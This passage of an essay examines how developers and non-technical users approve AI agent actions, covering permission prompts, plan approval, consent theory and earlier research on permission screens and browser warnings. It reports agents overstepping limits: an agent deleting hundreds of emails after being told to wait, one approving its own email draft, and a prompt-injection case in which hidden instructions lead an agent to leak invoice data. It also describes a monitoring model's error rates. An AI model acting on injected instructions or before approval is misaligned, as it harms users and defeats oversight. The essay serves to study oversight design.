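# How people approve the actions of AI agents: command-line prompts for developers and readable plans for non-technical users

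## What people are asked to approve: single commands and whole plans

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as files, a web browser, email or a command line. For example, an agent can delete old emails itself, whereas a chatbot can suggest which ones to delete. Because an agent's actions have real effects, many agents ask a person to approve some of them first.

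The approval request a person sees depends on the product and its intended user. A developer often sees the exact text of a single command. A non-technical user who wants help with travel or photographs may see a plan in everyday language. Approving a command and approving a plan are different decisions, so evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

The language model inside an agent produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call that names one operation and gives its exact arguments, and an ordinary program reads the call and executes it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a common standard for this exchange, the Model Context Protocol. The application that hosts the agent gets a list of tools from a server and then calls them one at a time. Independent developers can supply these tools, and no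 central authority verifies that a tool's name and description match what it does. A program between the agent and the server can hold each call until a rule allows it or a person approves it.

At a permission prompt, the user allows or denies one tool call before it runs. In a plan approval, the user accepts, changes or rejects the agent's whole list of intended steps before the agent starts work. A tool call is already in its final form when the permission prompt appears, so the user's answer can apply to exactly that call. The agent writes most of a plan's calls after the plan is approved, and quite different calls can fit the same line of the plan.

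### The developer's terminal

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, runs in a terminal, a window where the user types text commands. If a developer asks it to fix a failing test, it can read files without asking. In the basic configuration, the developer must approve any changes to files and any shell commands, which can do almost anything the user's own account can do. The program stops and shows the proposed action, and the developer can allow it once, allow it and not be asked again about actions of that kind, or deny it.

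A developer who chooses not to be asked again creates a standing rule that approves a whole class of actions in advance. A rule for a shell command is permanent but covers only that command in that project folder, while a rule for file edits expires with the session. Some prompts omit this option because Anthropic offers it only where the prompt can display everything the new rule would allow. On most prompts, the developer can also add a comment to the answer, such as a correction when refusing an action.

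How often the developer meets such a prompt depends on the permission mode of the session. Anthropic documents six.

| Permission mode | What runs without a prompt |
|---|---|
| Manual | File reads in the project folder and commands that only read |
| acceptEdits | The same, plus file edits and common file commands such as `rm` and `mv` inside the project folder |
| plan | Reading and exploration; edits normally wait until the user approves a plan |
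| auto | Routine reads and project edits, plus other actions that a second model lets through |
| dontAsk | Actions that need no approval or that a rule already allows; the program refuses the rest |
| bypassPermissions | Nearly everything, with no second model checking |

A rule that denies an action applies in all six modes, but the starting mode has changed. When Anthropic announced auto mode in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default was still to ask the user about every file write and shell command. Interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode, in which a second model checks tool calls before they run and blocks those it judges risky. Developers are therefore asked to approve far fewer single commands. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the motive was approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar prompts. Developers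 can still write a rule that always forces a prompt, and the program goes back to asking the user after the second model has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in total.

### Plans, and what consumer agents display

Developers approve plans as well. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, explores and writes a proposal. The developer can then approve it and continue in auto mode, approve it and review each edit by hand, or send the agent back to keep planning. A keystroke opens the plan in a text editor, where the developer can change it directly. Choosing auto mode also hands the review of later steps to the second model. This option is easy to choose, because pressing Shift+Tab at the prompt approves the plan, while elsewhere in the program it only switches modes.

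An agent for non-technical users can present the same choice in a few lines of text, with controls to proceed, edit or cancel. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agentic systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and found plans that users can edit before execution. In Cocoa, a research assistant and one of the 22 systems, users can assign each step to the agent or do it themselves.

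Users who are shown a plan also deal with permissions, which vary considerably between agents and even between modes of the same product. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that had a permission attached, and they found no way to grant approval in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they could not set permissions for that browser. The agent opened Gmail there without asking, although the same access required permission outside the browser.

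Anthropic's consumer products fell in between. The Claude chatbot offers "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval" for each tool, but under "Needs approval" it sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft, without notifying the user. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, Michael and Roesner could not withdraw access to a folder once they had given it. New sessions started without the permission, but older sessions kept it and the user could reopen them. All five products are closed-source and change quickly, so these observations cover only a few weeks of behaviour, and the explanation of the internal mechanism is partly a guess. Still, a user who has answered a prompt in one of these products cannot assume that it will ask again before the next similar action.

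### One deletion, seen from two sides

An invented case makes the difference concrete. A family keeps its photographs in a shared folder, and one member asks an agent to free some space. The agent proposes this command:

`find ~/Shared/Photos -name "*(1)*" -delete`

In a plan, the same step reads "Remove duplicate photos".

The command deletes all items with "(1)" in their names from the folder and everything beneath it, without moving them to a trash folder. A "(1)" often marks a second copy, because many programs add it when someone saves a file under a name already in use. But two phones can both produce a picture called IMG_0412.jpg, and the second one to reach the folder becomes IMG_0412(1).jpg even if it shows a different birthday party. The command checks only names, so it would delete that picture too. Since the folder syncs to relatives' devices, the deletions spread to them.

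A developer can read the rule and may notice that files with the same name don't necessarily have the same content. But she may not know whose pictures these are, and the command doesn't show that the folder syncs. The folder's owner knows the pictures and the relatives but cannot see the rule. His difficulty is the word "duplicate", which is the agent's conclusion but is presented in the plan as a description of the files. He could give a sensible answer if someone asked him whether to delete every picture with "(1)" in its name from everybody's devices, but he is not asked that.

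The two people also need different amounts of time and effort to check whether a request is what it seems. The developer can run the command without `-delete` to list the matching files, but somebody still has to open the pictures. The owner has no command to run, so he would have to suspect that he needs a list and ask the agent for one.

Real incidents have followed a similar pattern. In one case Anthropic adapted from its internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a code project. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a name pattern and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Claude Code's automated review now blocks such a command by default, along with the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. To lift such a block in conversation,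 the user must name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. That seems reasonable to ask of a developer, but the photo owner could not do it without knowing about the "(1)" rule.

An exact, readable command can still omit information the user needs to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. The agent follows instructions hidden in a vendor's note and copies raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. Later it asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the tool is permitted, and the file name looks ordinary. A prompt that displays only the pending call cannot expose the violation, because it lies in how the agent made the file several steps earlier.

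### An enforced gate and an instruction to wait

The approvals described so far are enforced gates, in which program code holds the tool call until a person or a rule releases it, whatever the model writes. Users can also simply tell an agent to ask first, but this is much weaker because the model may not follow the instruction. Michael and Roesner list this arrangement separately in their classification of permission systems, as "best-effort compliance from the agent".

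In February 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw deleted more than 200 messages from Summer Yue's inbox after she had told it to wait for her approval. Yue is a safety researcher and director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". It had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox before she tried it on her larger, real one. Fortune (2026) quoted her description of "watching it speedrun deleting your inbox". Krebs on Security (2026) reported that her screenshots showed her ordering it by instant message to stop. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

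LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* places the failure during compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can keep working with it. LatestLY is a minor outlet and the detail deserves some caution, but the mechanism is plausible, and Anthropic warns of it in its own product. The second model in auto mode treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block matching actions, but it rereads the instruction from the conversation each time, and compaction can remove it. Anthropic tells users who need a hard guarantee to write a deny rule.

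If the delete operation had required approval, the calls would have waited for Yue even if her agent had lost her instruction entirely. An approval requirement has to cover the right calls, though, and a setting's name doesn't guarantee that. Claude approved the draft email for itself under a setting called "Needs approval".

### The two approval rates

Testing whether an approval step works requires two measures. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or forbidden requests that a reviewer approves, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer approves. Hossain and colleagues use the first as their main measure and pair it with the second, because an interface can reduce unsafe approvals by making people reject everything.

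Each participant judged twelve requests, six harmful and six harmless. A reviewer who refuses all twelve has an unsafe approval rate of 0%, which is a perfect score, but also a legitimate approval rate of 0%, which makes the agent useless. A reviewer who approves all twelve scores 100% on both, and one who tosses a coin scores near 50% on both. The two rates are about the same in each case because the reviewer isn't telling harmful requests from harmless ones, an ability that only a gap between the rates would show.

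Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the unsafe approval rate, *U*, and the legitimate approval rate, *L*. If *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, accuracy is *h*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *h*)*L*. When one request in a hundred is harmful, a person who approves everything without reading is right 99% of the time. A count of approvals is also inadequate. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's prompts, but neither rate can be calculated from that figure without sorting the prompts into harmful and harmless.

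Automated reviewers face the same trade-off, and Anthropic measured it for auto mode. Its reviewing model first makes a fast yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. This step approved 91.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees and 6.6% of a set of actions in which the agent had exceeded its task. A slower second review of the flagged calls raised the legitimate approval rate to 99.6% and the unsafe approval rate to 17%. The 17% is a rough figure because the set of unsafe actions contained only 52.

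Studies also define harmful requests differently. Hossain and colleagues count violations of a restriction that the user stated. Yan counts overreach, meaning actions beyond the task the user gave, and treats whether the user would like the action as a separate question, since someone may be glad of travel insurance they never asked for. Yan also measures whether actions ran, including those never put to the user. This matters for products that seldom ask, because an agent that never asks for approval produces no unsafe approvals, however much damage it does.

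### What interfaces offer around the approval

Feng and colleagues collected interface elements of the 22 systems they studied from papers, demonstrations and direct use, and grouped them into six recurring patterns. Most of these patterns concern the time before or after the approval itself.

The first pattern is to show the user the agent's thoughts, plans and actions, and it includes plan approval. The user can follow what the agent is doing and why, but this helps only to the extent that the stated reasons match the process that produced the action. Oversight suffers when the user sees too little detail, but too much is overwhelming. Plan graphs and audit trails are attempts to show the right amount. Another pattern is customizable rules, which let the user set when the agent should ask for approval. These rules can be ambiguous, and agents can subtly steer the user towards approving.

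Control transfer lets the user interrupt the agent or take over the task, which Yue could not do from her phone. A stop button also doesn't settle what should happen to an action that is already half done. In watch mode, which some agents enter on banking or email sites, the user has to supervise directly while the agent collects less information from the screen. Feng and colleagues compare this with cars that require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, though the drivers may be thinking about something else.

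Editable memory lets users inspect and correct what the agent has inferred about them. The last pattern is the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. Many systems show that the agent is working in a sandbox, but few show whether the isolation still holds. Feng and colleagues want regulators to start with this pattern, because developers already have commercial reasons to make an agent's thoughts visible but much less reason to report whether a sandbox is still isolated. They base their case for all six patterns on inspecting interfaces and on earlier governance proposals. They did not test the patterns on users, and they recommend that regulators do so in case a required element backfires.

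## What would make an approval count as consent

An enforced gate lets an agent act once someone clicks "Allow", whether or not that person understood the request. In medicine, a signed form can likewise let an operation go ahead even if the patient never read it. Faden and Beauchamp distinguish two meanings of "informed consent" in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (1986). In the first, a person autonomously authorises a professional to do something. The second, which they call effective consent, is any consent that satisfies an institution's rules.

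Legally valid consent and full authorisation can each occur without the other. Faden and Beauchamp cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form was valid if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even when the actual patient did not. They also imagine a nineteen-year-old who has long expected that her twin might need one of her kidneys, and who agrees to the transplant after detailed discussions. She fully authorises the operation, but her consent has no legal effect in a state where patients must be twenty-one to consent.

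A click on a permission prompt is effective consent, because the program then runs the tool call. Whether it is also an autonomous authorisation depends on the person who clicked. Faden and Beauchamp propose a way of comparing consent rules that also works for approval interfaces. Other things being equal, the better rules produce more autonomous authorisations, let fewer uninformed approvals through and turn fewer informed ones away.

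### Two accounts of consent

Writers on medical ethics and law usually break informed consent into five elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the consent itself. Faden and Beauchamp report wide agreement on this list but reject it as a definition, partly because its emphasis on disclosure comes from malpractice law. A physician who already understands the operation she needs can consent to it without any disclosure. In their own definition, the person must have substantial understanding, be substantially free of control by others, act intentionally and authorise the professional to proceed. They treat competence separately, as a question of whom an institution should ask for consent.

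They restrict the term to medicine and research. They concede that the concept could extend to appliance repairs or "hiring an agent" (a human one), but found no significant document on the subject that used it so broadly. Applying it to software therefore goes beyond their usage, although none of the four conditions requires a medical setting.

Human-computer interaction researchers have a second account, drawn from feminist and legal work on sexual consent. In *Yes*, Im, Dimond and colleagues (2021) apply it to social platforms and give consent five properties: voluntary, informed, revertible, specific and unburdensome. Unburdensome means that consenting must not take so much effort that people agree when they would rather refuse. *Advancing a Consent-Forward Paradigm for Digital Mental Health Data* (2024) has since extended the framework to the data that mental health tools collect. Im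 and colleagues think the framework is strongest between people and admit that it doesn't explain problems such as misinformation. The framework fits agent actions that directly affect another person, such as sending an email, better than actions such as deleting a file.

### How prompts and plans measure up

The photo command from the previous section shows exactly which operation will run. A developer who knows `find` is in much the same position as the physician and needs little explanation of the syntax, though she does need to learn that the folder syncs. The folder's owner sees the same command and understands almost none of it. Im and colleagues require information to be correct and accessible, and the command is correct but not accessible to him. He can understand the line "Remove duplicate photos", but it is correct only if the agent has compared the pictures.

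Faden and Beauchamp define competence as the ability to perform a particular task, and they treat it as a matter of degree. In their example, an experienced surgeon can judge a proposed operation on her own body better than a scared young recruit can. By this standard, the owner is competent to decide which pictures the family keeps but not to judge a rule about file names, while the developer may be competent to judge the rule but not to choose the pictures. When a patient cannot make a medical decision, somebody else has to authorise the treatment. An agent, however, normally asks whoever is using it for approval, without checking whether that person is competent to decide.

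Nobody forces a user to click "Allow", but if they refuse, the agent stops and the task remains undone. Im and colleagues give a much harsher example of nominal choice, in which Americans can technically object to a police search but many have good reason not to. They also want consent to be enthusiastic, which seems an odd requirement for a shell command, but the associated rule that "no" is the default until someone says yes suits agents well. An enforced approval gate follows this rule. Claude Code's Shift+Tab shortcut follows it less well, because people can approve a plan with it by accident.

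Authorisation is more demanding than agreement. Faden and Beauchamp compare a patient who merely goes along with the doctor's orders to a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal. A person who authorises something takes on some responsibility for it and knowingly gives someone else the authority to do it. That authority can be broad enough to let a doctor make every decision about a patient's treatment. So approving a standing rule or a loosely worded plan can still be real consent if the user understands how much authority they are giving. On this account, users can also consent to a plan without writing or editing it.

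The photo owner's approval fails for a different reason. He authorised the removal of duplicates, but the agent chose which files to delete by their names. He had not authorised deleting the picture of the other birthday party, even though he approved the command that deleted it. The encyclopedia article *Informed Consent* reproduces a longer list of elements by Beauchamp and Childress, which separates the professional's recommendation of a plan from the patient's authorisation of the chosen plan. A user who sees only one plan gets the recommendation and the request for authorisation together, with no other plan to compare.

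The two accounts differ on how much one approval can cover. For Im and colleagues, consent to one action doesn't extend to the next, which counts against broad plans and "don't ask again". But a separate request for every tool call would soon become burdensome, and they acknowledge that complicated consent steps everywhere would be extraordinarily hard on users. Approving a plan is less burdensome than answering single prompts, but also less specific. I don't think either account settles how to balance specificity against burden.

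Revertibility covers both withdrawing permission and undoing what has happened. Im and colleagues note that a person can remove an ex-partner's tags from a social media profile, but only one at a time. Some agents, such as Claude Cowork with its folder access, offer less. Users can't undo a deletion that bypasses the trash, whether they approved it as a command or as a line in a plan, so it is more important to get that approval right.

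EU law treats consent and oversight separately. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is one of several legal grounds for processing personal data. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EDPB Adopts Updated Consent Guidance* (2020), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and it should be reversible. National Law Review's *EDPB Issues Updated Consent Guidelines While German Federal Supreme Court Follows* reports that the organisation must also be able to prove it obtained valid consent. These rules concern personal data, so they usually don't apply to a click that lets an agent run a software test.

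Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must enable the people overseeing these systems to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming this bias in a statute. The duties have not yet taken effect. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives their start date as 2 December 2027, moved from 2 August 2026, for the high-risk uses in the act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI systems covered by the EU product laws in Annex I. An agent that tidies family photographs would probably fall outside both groups, and knowing about automation bias would not help its owner understand a command.

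### The distance between a display and a decision

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes the work of interpreting a system's output as crossing a "gulf of evaluation". The gulf is wide when the output is in different terms from the user's goal. For example, if an operator wants to control how fast water rises in a tank but the gauge shows only the current level, the operator has to remember earlier readings and work out the rate. Displaying the rate removes that work.

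The photo command is like the level gauge. It determines which files will disappear, but the owner would have to work out which pictures match its name pattern. The plan is already in his terms, but it calls photos "duplicates" based only on their file names, as if the tank's display showed a rate that nobody had measured. To narrow the gulf, a display therefore has to be accurate as well as familiar.

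Hutchins and colleagues wrote about how users judge the result of an action, but someone approving a tool call has to judge the action before it happens. Hossain and colleagues apply the idea to approvals and argue that a full log of an agent's steps can widen the gulf. The log contains all the evidence, but the reader has to work out which earlier steps bear on the current request.

With practice, people translate more easily between their own terms and the interface's, though the gulf between the two is no smaller. Hutchins and colleagues quote an expert user of the text editor vi who thinks "delete that word" and finds he has already typed the command. He still translates his intention into the editor's language, but from memory. A developer who has read hundreds of shell commands can likewise interpret a new one from memory. She may also start answering prompts based on her memory of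 similar commands, without interpreting the new one, a risk known from research on habituation to security warnings.

### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats checking an AI's answer as a choice in which people weigh the effort of verifying it against the ease of accepting it. This could explain why many earlier experiments found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, or agreeing with the AI when it is wrong. In a reading-comprehension task, for instance, studying the AI's explanation takes about as much effort as reading the passage, so the explanation does not make checking easier.

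In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, an explanation made no difference to how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. In harder mazes, where an explanation saved more work, they accepted fewer wrong answers. Explanations that were easier to understand helped more, and people checked more carefully when a correct answer earned them more money.

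The result supports making approvals easier to verify, but a maze is unusually well suited to checking because anyone willing to trace the corridors can find out whether the AI chose the right exit. The photo owner could study the command for an hour and still not know whether it was safe, so for him the chance that checking will succeed matters as much as the effort it takes.

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues on similar economic grounds that users who ignore security advice are often behaving rationally. He considers an attack that hits 1% of users each year and takes each victim ten hours to clear up. Averaged over all users, the time lost is about 0.98 seconds a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow each day uses more of people's time than the attack does, even if it always works. If it worked only half the time, the limit would fall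 to about half a second.

Part of Herley's case does not carry over to agents. He relied on American banks reimbursing customers for most online fraud, but no bank can reimburse a family for lost photographs. His figures are also from 2009. His method still works, because approval prompts also require a little effort many times to prevent a rare loss.

### When reading a prompt pays

Herley's reasoning, with an allowance for readers who miss the problem, gives a simple rule. Reading a prompt before answering it pays when

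*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the action is bad, *d* is the chance that this reader would spot the problem by reading, *L* is the loss that refusing the action would avoid, and *c* is the effort of reading (the verification cost). The numbers in this table are invented.

| Reader | *p* | *d* | *L* | Expected gain from reading | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, own machine | 1/500 | 0.5 | $2,000 | $2.00 | $0.50 |
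| Non-technical user | 1/500 | 0.05 | $2,000 | $0.20 | $0.50 |
| Developer, sandbox | 1/500 | 0.5 | $100 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

On her own machine, reading the text costs the developer 50 cents and gains her $2, so she should read it. The same 50 cents would gain the non-technical user only 20 cents, and the developer in the sandbox only 10. Those two may both click through without reading, and a record of their clicks would look the same, even though the non-technical user skips the text because it tells him little and the developer skips it because little can go wrong in the sandbox.

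An improvement that helps one of them may therefore do nothing for the other. Reading would become worthwhile for the non-technical user if a clearer display let him catch one bad action in eight, since 1/500 × 1/8 × $2,000 is 50 cents. In the sandbox, a developer would gain only 20 cents by reading even if she caught every bad action, so she needs fewer prompts, or prompts that take less time.

Each approval he gives without reading also carries a much higher expected loss, $4 compared with 20 cents in the sandbox. If the step is worth less than $4 to him, he would do better to refuse it unread. The inequality doesn't include that option because it only compares reading with approving blindly.

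### Where the two groups should differ

The model and the conditions of consent suggest several differences between developers and non-technical users.

- Developers should catch more harmful commands when the harm is visible in the text. Their advantage should shrink when it depends on something the command omits, such as a synced folder or the origin of an attachment.
- Non-technical users often know better what is at stake in their own affairs. They should do relatively well when a request names a recipient, a price or a particular picture, and badly when the damage depends on how the software works.
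- Developers can often restore an earlier version of their code or work in a sandbox. They have good reason to approve such work quickly, so a fast click from a developer is weak evidence of carelessness. Neither group can easily take back a sent email.
- Developers who approve commands one at a time should suffer more from approval fatigue. At 50 cents each, a hundred prompts cost $50 of attention. A user who approves one plan avoids most of that but takes a larger risk with a single answer. If each of twenty steps independently has a 1-in-500 chance of being bad, the plan has about a 4% chance of containing at least one bad step.
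- A developer who dislikes a command can suggest another, such as moving the files to a trash folder. A non-technical user who can't think of an alternative has to choose between a doubtful action and no action, and should approve more doubtful requests as a result. Offering that user a safer option may help more than a longer warning.

These differences depend more on people's knowledge and circumstances than on their job titles. A developer whose agent is booking a family holiday may have no commands to read and no way to undo a payment.

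### What the model leaves out

People do not know *p* or *d*. If one action in 500 is bad, a person who has answered 200 prompts has about a two-in-three chance of never having encountered a bad one. That person could easily conclude that the agent is safe, and so could someone who approved a bad action and never noticed the damage. People's own *d* is just as hard to learn, because a missed problem gives no signal at the time. The inequality shows when reading is worth the effort, but people may judge this quite differently.

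It also leaves out the harm from wrong refusals. A nervous reader may refuse harmless requests, and with 499 of them for every bad one, even occasional mistakes add up. *L* also depends on whose losses count. The photo owner may consider only his own copies, although the deletion also removes pictures from his relatives' devices.

Consent matters even when nothing goes wrong. Im and colleagues argue that a forced act is non-consensual even if the person subjected to it ends up enjoying it, and Faden and Beauchamp justify informed consent chiefly by respect for autonomous action. Suppose an agent sends a friend a tactful apology in the user's name without asking. The friendship may improve and nothing may be lost, but the user never decided to apologise. This is a reason for an agent to keep asking before it speaks for someone, even if the expected loss alone would never justify the time it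 takes to read the prompt.

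## What earlier permission screens and security warnings showed

Phones and web browsers asked people for permission long before agents did. Studies of those requests measured how often people read them and how much they learned from them. The figures for both in the previous section were invented. Some studies also recorded how users with technical skills behaved, though usually indirectly.

### The Android permission list

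In 2011, Android phones listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation, and users could only accept the whole list or cancel. Android 2.2 defined 134 permissions, such as reading the contact list or sending text messages. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed another 25 in a coffee shop.

The interviewers hid their interest in security and asked people to install a coupon app on their own phones. Once a participant had passed the permissions page, an interviewer asked what had been on it. Of 24 participants, four had looked at the permissions, ten had not looked but knew the page listed them, and ten didn't know the list existed. In the survey, which relied on people's memory of their last installation, nearly the same share, 17.5%, said they had looked. Three of the people who knew about the list said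 they used to read it but had stopped. About 90% of apps displayed a permission warning at the time, so these three had probably seen many warnings.

Survey respondents also answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. Only eight of 302 people got all three right, but an answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones. 53% of answers contained at least one correct option. Interview participants averaged only 39% when explaining the permissions of an app they already used.

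Much of the confusion came from the large, non-technical headings above the permissions. The permission to make phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money". In the survey, 30 of 83 people said it let an app place calls, and 27 wrongly said it let an app charge purchases to their credit card. The heading was easy to read but much broader than the permission beneath it. A plan written in everyday language, such as "Remove duplicate photos", can mislead in the same way.

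Felt and colleagues recommended that Android name risks instead of resources, so that "full Internet access" might become "use your data plan", but they did not test the new wording. They also advised Android to wait until people understood permissions better before letting them grant permissions one at a time, because until then the extra choices would complicate the screen without giving users more control.

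Refusing an app was weak evidence that someone understood permissions. In the survey, 57% of respondents claimed to have rejected an app because of its permissions, but only five of the 25 interviewees could describe a case. Two of those five explained permissions badly, including one who explained none correctly.

### Dialogs that resemble a licence agreement

Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, varying three of its features to produce twelve versions. People were less likely to consent when the wording was polite or when the button text presented the decision as voluntary. They were more likely to consent when the dialog looked like a software licence agreement.

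Böhme and Köpsell attribute this to habit. People usually have to accept a licence agreement to continue, so they also click accept on a dialog that looks like one. They present this as a presumption, and the clicks may have another explanation, which is that people learned from the voluntary-sounding button that they could refuse. In that case the lower consent rate was an improvement, because some of the people who saw the other versions had agreed only because they thought they had to.

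Later experiments on cookie notices also found that wording and defaults affect people's decisions. Berens, Dietmann and colleagues found in *Cookie Disclaimers* (2022) that the wording of the reject button changed acceptance independently of how the button looked. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), a field study with 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site, found that the number of choices and the preselected options also affected decisions. In *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* (2020), Machuletz and Böhme tested 150 students and found that those shown a highlighted "select all" button accepted cookies for more purposes, were worse at recalling what they had chosen, and more often regretted it when reminded. None of these studies tested the explanation about licence agreements.

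An agent's approval rate depends partly on how its buttons look. If a company highlights "Approve plan" and puts "Edit" in small grey text, more people will probably approve the same plan.

### Browser warnings in everyday use

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded what happened after 25,405,944 malware, phishing and certificate (SSL) warnings in Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox, using data from people who had agreed to share usage statistics. Malware warnings appear before a site that may infect the computer, and phishing warnings appear before one that imitates another site to steal passwords. Certificate warnings appear when the browser cannot verify a site's identity. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, or the site's owner may have set it up badly.

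The click-through rate is the share of warnings that people dismiss to continue to the site. In Firefox, it was 7.2% for malware warnings, 9.1% for phishing warnings and 33.0% for certificate warnings. In Chrome, the same three rates were 23.2%, 18.0% and 70.2%. People heeded most warnings of every kind except Chrome's certificate warnings, which was a surprise because a decade of laboratory studies had suggested that people often ignore them.

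Some earlier studies overstated how often people ignore warnings because they were run in a laboratory. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2009 experiment by Sunshine and colleagues in which 55% of participants clicked through Firefox's certificate warning on their bank's website. Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated it with a more representative sample and found that 80% clicked through, but 46% of their participants said they had continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Experiments on agents have a similar weakness when participants judge invented requests with nothing of their own at stake.

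### Whether technical skill brought caution

Browser telemetry doesn't record users' professions, so Akhawe and Felt assumed, without checking, that people who used Linux or ran "nightly" test versions of the browser were probably more skilled. The table gives click-through rates for both groups, but omits Firefox's certificate warning, for which the Linux sample was only 58.

| Warning | Windows | Linux | Standard version | Nightly version |
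|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox malware | 7.1% | 18.2% | 7.2% | 7.1% |
| Firefox phishing | 8.9% | 34.8% | 9.1% | 25.9% |
| Chrome malware | 23.5% | 13.9% | 23.2% | 54.8% |
| Chrome phishing | 17.9% | 31.0% | 18.0% | 20.4% |
| Chrome certificate | 71.1% | 64.2% | 70.2% | 74.0% |

Linux users ignored phishing warnings far more often than Windows users did. Linux gives no protection against a fake login page, though the scarcity of Linux malware might justify ignoring a malware warning. Nearly all the phishing warnings were correct, so these users were not spotting false alarms. However, Linux users were more cautious than Windows users about Chrome's malware warning, and users of Firefox's nightly builds responded to Firefox's malware warning as other users did.

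Clicking through a warning doesn't always lead to harm. A phishing page steals a password only from someone who types one in, so a skilled user might open it out of curiosity and lose nothing. Akhawe and Felt suggest curiosity, confidence in one's own computer and irritation at being patronised as possible explanations. Researchers can't distinguish these motives from carelessness by counting clicks.

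Interviews suggest the opposite. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues asked 20 people about a certificate warning on a bank's website, and Akhawe and Felt report that the advanced users said they would not click through, while the novices said they would. Both results could be right, because the interviews covered what people said about one serious case, while the telemetry covers what people did on every kind of site.

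One of the Android interviewees, who had some experience developing Android apps, wrongly said that an app on his phone could send text messages. He didn't know whether Android had a separate permission for texting, so he assumed that two other permissions covered it. Felt and colleagues point out that users can work out what an app cannot do only if they know which permissions are missing from its list. This is a single case, but it shows that someone who can program may still lack the specific fact needed for a decision. A developer whose agent uses an unfamiliar cloud service is in much the same position.

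The evidence on technical skill is limited. It is enough to reject the assumption that technical users are reliably more careful, but not to show that they are less careful.

### What redesign changed

Users clicked through Chrome's certificate warnings more often than Firefox's, by 37 percentage points. Firefox's design, which had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title, may explain some of the gap, but part of it came from how the browsers counted. Chrome didn't let users proceed at all on some important sites, such as PayPal, and its count left out those warnings, which people would probably have heeded. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 of the 37 points.

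Firefox also remembered exceptions by default. In the paper's example, someone leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times. Firefox shows two warnings and records one click-through (50%), while Chrome shows ten warnings and records nine click-throughs (90%) for the same behaviour. An agent's "don't ask again" option affects approval counts in the same way, because the standing rule keeps later approvals out of the record.

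Extra clicks did little to deter people from bypassing browser warnings. Chrome's designers had added a second click to the malware and phishing warnings as an obstacle, yet people bypassed them more often than Firefox's one-click versions. Of the Firefox users who took the first two steps past a certificate warning, 84% also took the third. Akhawe and Felt suspect that people decide once and then click whatever is necessary. A field experiment on cookie notices in *Data Sharing and Website Competition* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2024) seems to contradict this, because hiding options behind an extra click influenced people more than any other manipulative design tested. The reason may be that this click came before people had seen all their choices, while the browsers' extra clicks came after they had decided. If so, a second "Are you sure?" will add little to an agent's prompt, but hiding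 the button for editing a plan could have a large effect.

People's responses also depended on where the warning put the facts. Chrome explained the specific certificate error in the main text, and click-through ranged from 57.4% for expired certificates to 81.8% for certificates from an untrusted issuer. Firefox listed the error in a later dialog, where people confirmed at similar rates whatever the error was. Chrome users opened the "Help me understand" link on only 1.6% of certificate warnings, and no Firefox user in the sample opened "Technical Details". If an agent's prompt puts the list of affected files behind a link, few people are likely to read it.

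### Repetition and warnings that change

Habituation is a weaker response to something a person has seen many times. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned the brains and tracked the eye movements of 15 people on five consecutive days. Each person saw 40 security warnings four times a day, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe each warning was. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the other half were "polymorphic", meaning their appearance varied, with a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom.

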